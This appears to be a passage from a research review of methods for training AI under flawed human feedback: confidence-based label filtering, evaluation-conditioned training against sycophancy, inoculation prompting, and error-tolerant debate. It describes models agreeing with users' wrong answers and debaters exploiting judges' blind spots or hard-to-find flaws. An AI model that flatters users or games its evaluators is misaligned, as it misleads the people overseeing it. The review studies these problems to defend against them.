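Suppose developers want 95% confidence that at most 10% of the labels they keep are wrong. If 2% of the labels they check above the threshold are wrong, they need to check about 235 of them. Developers who try many thresholds and pick the best one would need a stricter bound. In the published example, the chosen threshold kept 16.1% of the available labels. The procedure requires correct answers to the target task, which developers lack when the task is hard to supervise.

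The method would also have to change for human evaluators, because nobody can read a person's internal activity in this way. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work. AISI asks whether developers could use people's confidence instead, giving less weight to hesitant judgements or to people whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. This should help with mistakes that people partly suspect, but it could give even more weight to a shared misconception.

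A language model's stated confidence may also be unreliable. Four of the five Qwen3 students trained on chess did worse with the labels the weak model claimed to be most confident about than with labels chosen at random. An evaluator's internal activity might contain better evidence, but a trust function has to learn to recognise mistakes from an answer key. If the people who wrote the key shared the evaluators' misconception, the function would learn to trust that misconception.

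### Telling the model how good its evaluator is

A model can't tell good feedback from bad if both arrive in the same form. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they replace it with a description of a better evaluator than any used in training. They hope that the model learns how behaviour should change with the quality of evaluation and extends that pattern to the better evaluator.

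They tested this on sycophancy, using a 7-billion-parameter language model and reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained a simple addition problem and a user's proposed answer, and the model had to say whether the answer was correct. About half of the proposed answers were wrong. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
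| User's answer is right | max(1, s) | 0 |
| User's answer is wrong | s | 1 |

The prompt gave the suggestibility, s, as a percentage of 1.5. During training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, so the percentages ranged from 33% to 100%. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with the percentage set to 0%.

Correcting a wrong answer earns more than agreeing with it when s is below 1, and less when s is above 1. An evaluator with s = 0.6, for example, gives 1 for correcting the answer and 0.6 for agreeing with it. Since s averaged 1 in training, a model that couldn't see the label would earn the same on average either way.

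| Training | Wrongful agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels assigned at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures for the trained models are averages over nine runs. Training without labels left the model about as sycophantic as before, as the balanced reward would suggest. Training with correct labels cut wrongful agreement by more than half. Random labels had no such effect, so the improvement can't have come just from adding text to the prompt. The model learned to use the correct labels in only six of the nine runs, and remained sycophantic in the other three. If those three stayed close to the starting level, wrongful agreement in the six successful runs must have averaged roughly 10%.

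The test was also easier than the problem it represents. In half of the training examples, s was below 1 and the reward already favoured honesty. The model therefore had to recognise from the label when honesty would be rewarded and apply that rule to even lower percentages. A harder test would train the model only with values of s above 1, so that every evaluator preferred wrongful agreement, and check whether it still became honest at 0%. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it every 50 steps at s = 0.25, within the held-out range. They could do this only because they knew the sums.

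Their other experiment dealt with political bias. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on responses written from four perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and described the perspective in each prompt. At test time, they prompted the model for an unbiased perspective. An AI grader then judged whether the model handled paired requests from opposing sides equally well. The model did so for 64.8% of pairs, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same responses without the descriptions.

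The original model scored 82.0% with the same unbiased instruction and no training. Harris and colleagues reply that it had not been trained on the biased data, so it can't show whether labels help a model recover from biased training. That is a fair answer to their research question, but it is less reassuring for a developer who could leave the biased data out. The original model did, however, refuse far more requests. The grader also belonged to the same family as the model that wrote the training responses, which may have inflated the results.

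Harris and colleagues discuss two objections to the method. The first is that developers may describe their evaluators wrongly, and the model could learn from the mistakes in the description. Harris and colleagues accept this, but think describing how feedback was produced is easier than producing feedback that captures what people want. The second is that a model might treat the label as a clue to which real evaluator will judge its work. It would then have little reason to take a description of a perfect evaluator seriously, because no such evaluator exists. They expect the model to give the description some weight anyway, but are uncertain.

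The reply to the first objection works well for the robot hand. Its trainers could have labelled some judgements "one camera" and others "two cameras", then asked for behaviour that would satisfy someone who knew the object's exact position. They wouldn't have needed to know which judgements were wrong. Useful labels are much harder to write when the evaluators don't know what makes a research direction promising. A developer who shared the evaluators' misconception might label the worst of them as the best, and the model would then extrapolate in the wrong direction.

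A related method, inoculation prompting, also changes the prompts and leaves the flawed feedback alone. Harris and colleagues credit Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues with introducing it in 2025. Developers add an instruction or justification for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then remove it when they use the model. A prompt for the addition task might say, "Agree with the user even if the answer is wrong." The model can then learn to agree as a way of following the instruction, which makes it less likely to become sycophantic in general.

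Developers have to name the unwanted behaviour to write an inoculation prompt, so they can't write one for a mistake they haven't noticed. In evaluation-conditioned training, they can describe an evaluator as hurried or inexpert without knowing what errors resulted. But the model has to infer what a better evaluator would want, whereas after inoculation it only has to stop the behaviour it was prompted to produce in training. Harris and colleagues did not compare the methods experimentally.

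### Debate with a limited number of wrong answers

Another proposal is a debate whose rules allow for human error. Two AI models argue about a claim, and a person settles the points they disagree on. The person doesn't have to check the whole argument, because the debaters have a reason to point out its weakest part. A critic that points out faults to a reviewer is similar, but in a debate the other side can answer.

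Debate depends on the person answering those narrower questions correctly. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people always will, since breaking up a difficult judgement may leave smaller ones on which experts still disagree. They think breaking it up can help as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. AISI's research agenda also notes that debaters in earlier human experiments could win by using ambiguous language or arguments with flaws that were hard to find. A newer form of debate is meant to stop debaters from winning with hard-to-find flaws under certain conditions, but AISI lists testing it with people as future work.

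In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI suggested a way to make debate tolerate systematic human error. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, drawn from some specified distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a claim is true, and her opponent, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob gets an extra power:

1. He chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than a share ε of the distribution.
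2. Whenever the debate depends on a person's answer to a question in that set, Bob can replace the answer with any other.

If both debaters can reason without limit and play as well as possible, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives changes to any share ε of the answers. Suppose she argues for a false claim that seems true only because people have answered some questions wrongly. If the wrong answers make up no more than a share ε of the total, Bob can put all of those questions in his set and supply the correct answers, so the developers don't need to know where the errors are as long as Bob does.

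The drawback of this protection is that Bob can also replace correct answers. Suppose Alice's claim depends on a majority of 100 answers, each to a question that makes up 0.1% of the distribution. If ε is 2%, Bob can change 20 of them. Alice still wins if at least 71 answers support her, because at least 51 will remain. If only 65 do, she loses, even if all 65 were correct.

A comment on Irving's proposal illustrates how severe this could be by replacing the person with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop. If the debate is about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's possible answers are relevant. Bob can rewrite all the relevant answers, so Alice loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle. True claims about narrow, specialised subjects might fail in the same way.

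Bob's set may also be far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up, the system asks Cliff whether to reject the human answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to earlier questions. It also tests Cliff on random questions to check that he stays within the limit. But Cliff must have worked out a good strategy before seeing how the debate develops. Irving is also less sure what the rules would guarantee for debaters with limited computing power, who could use only sets that are easy to describe.

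### Which questions the limit applies to

The limit means little until someone specifies the distribution of questions, because the questions people ordinarily answer can be very different from the ones trained debaters bring to them.

Suppose questions about a subtle timing fault make up 0.5% of ordinary questions about software, and people always get them wrong. They get 0.1% of the other questions wrong, so their overall error rate is about 0.6%, below a limit of 1%. If debaters learn to steer arguments towards timing faults, so that 80% of the questions they raise are about them, people will be wrong on about 80% of the questions raised, although their judgement is no worse than before.

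If the rules measure Bob's share on the debaters' questions, he can replace only 1% of the answers, far too few to correct the errors. If they measure it on ordinary questions, he can replace every answer about timing faults and so correct all the errors, but Alice could no longer use any human answer about timing to support a true claim. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters ask, but as Irving notes, they may not know the ordinary distribution. Either way, developers have to assume that the error rate is below the limit.

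Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on cryptography and decision theory, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify. Dai objected that many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with people's answers, so no experiment can measure the error rate on those questions.

Irving offered two partial answers. Where more resources lead to more accurate judgements, researchers could give a sample of questions to larger teams with more expertise and time. If they also know the distribution, comparing the teams' answers with those of ordinary evaluators would give them some information about ε. For example, if a careful team disagrees with the evaluators on 30 of 1,000 questions and is right each time, the error rate in the sample is at least 3%. The count misses any mistake that the team shares with the evaluators,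 so the comparison can show that a limit on the error rate is too low but not that it is high enough.

Irving's other answer was to raise ε until debate stopped being useful for some task, such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing", but expected developers to use something like it for many safety settings. The resulting margin for error may be smaller than the one they need. If debate stops being useful above an ε of 2% and people are wrong on 5% of the questions, Bob can correct fewer than half of their mistakes.
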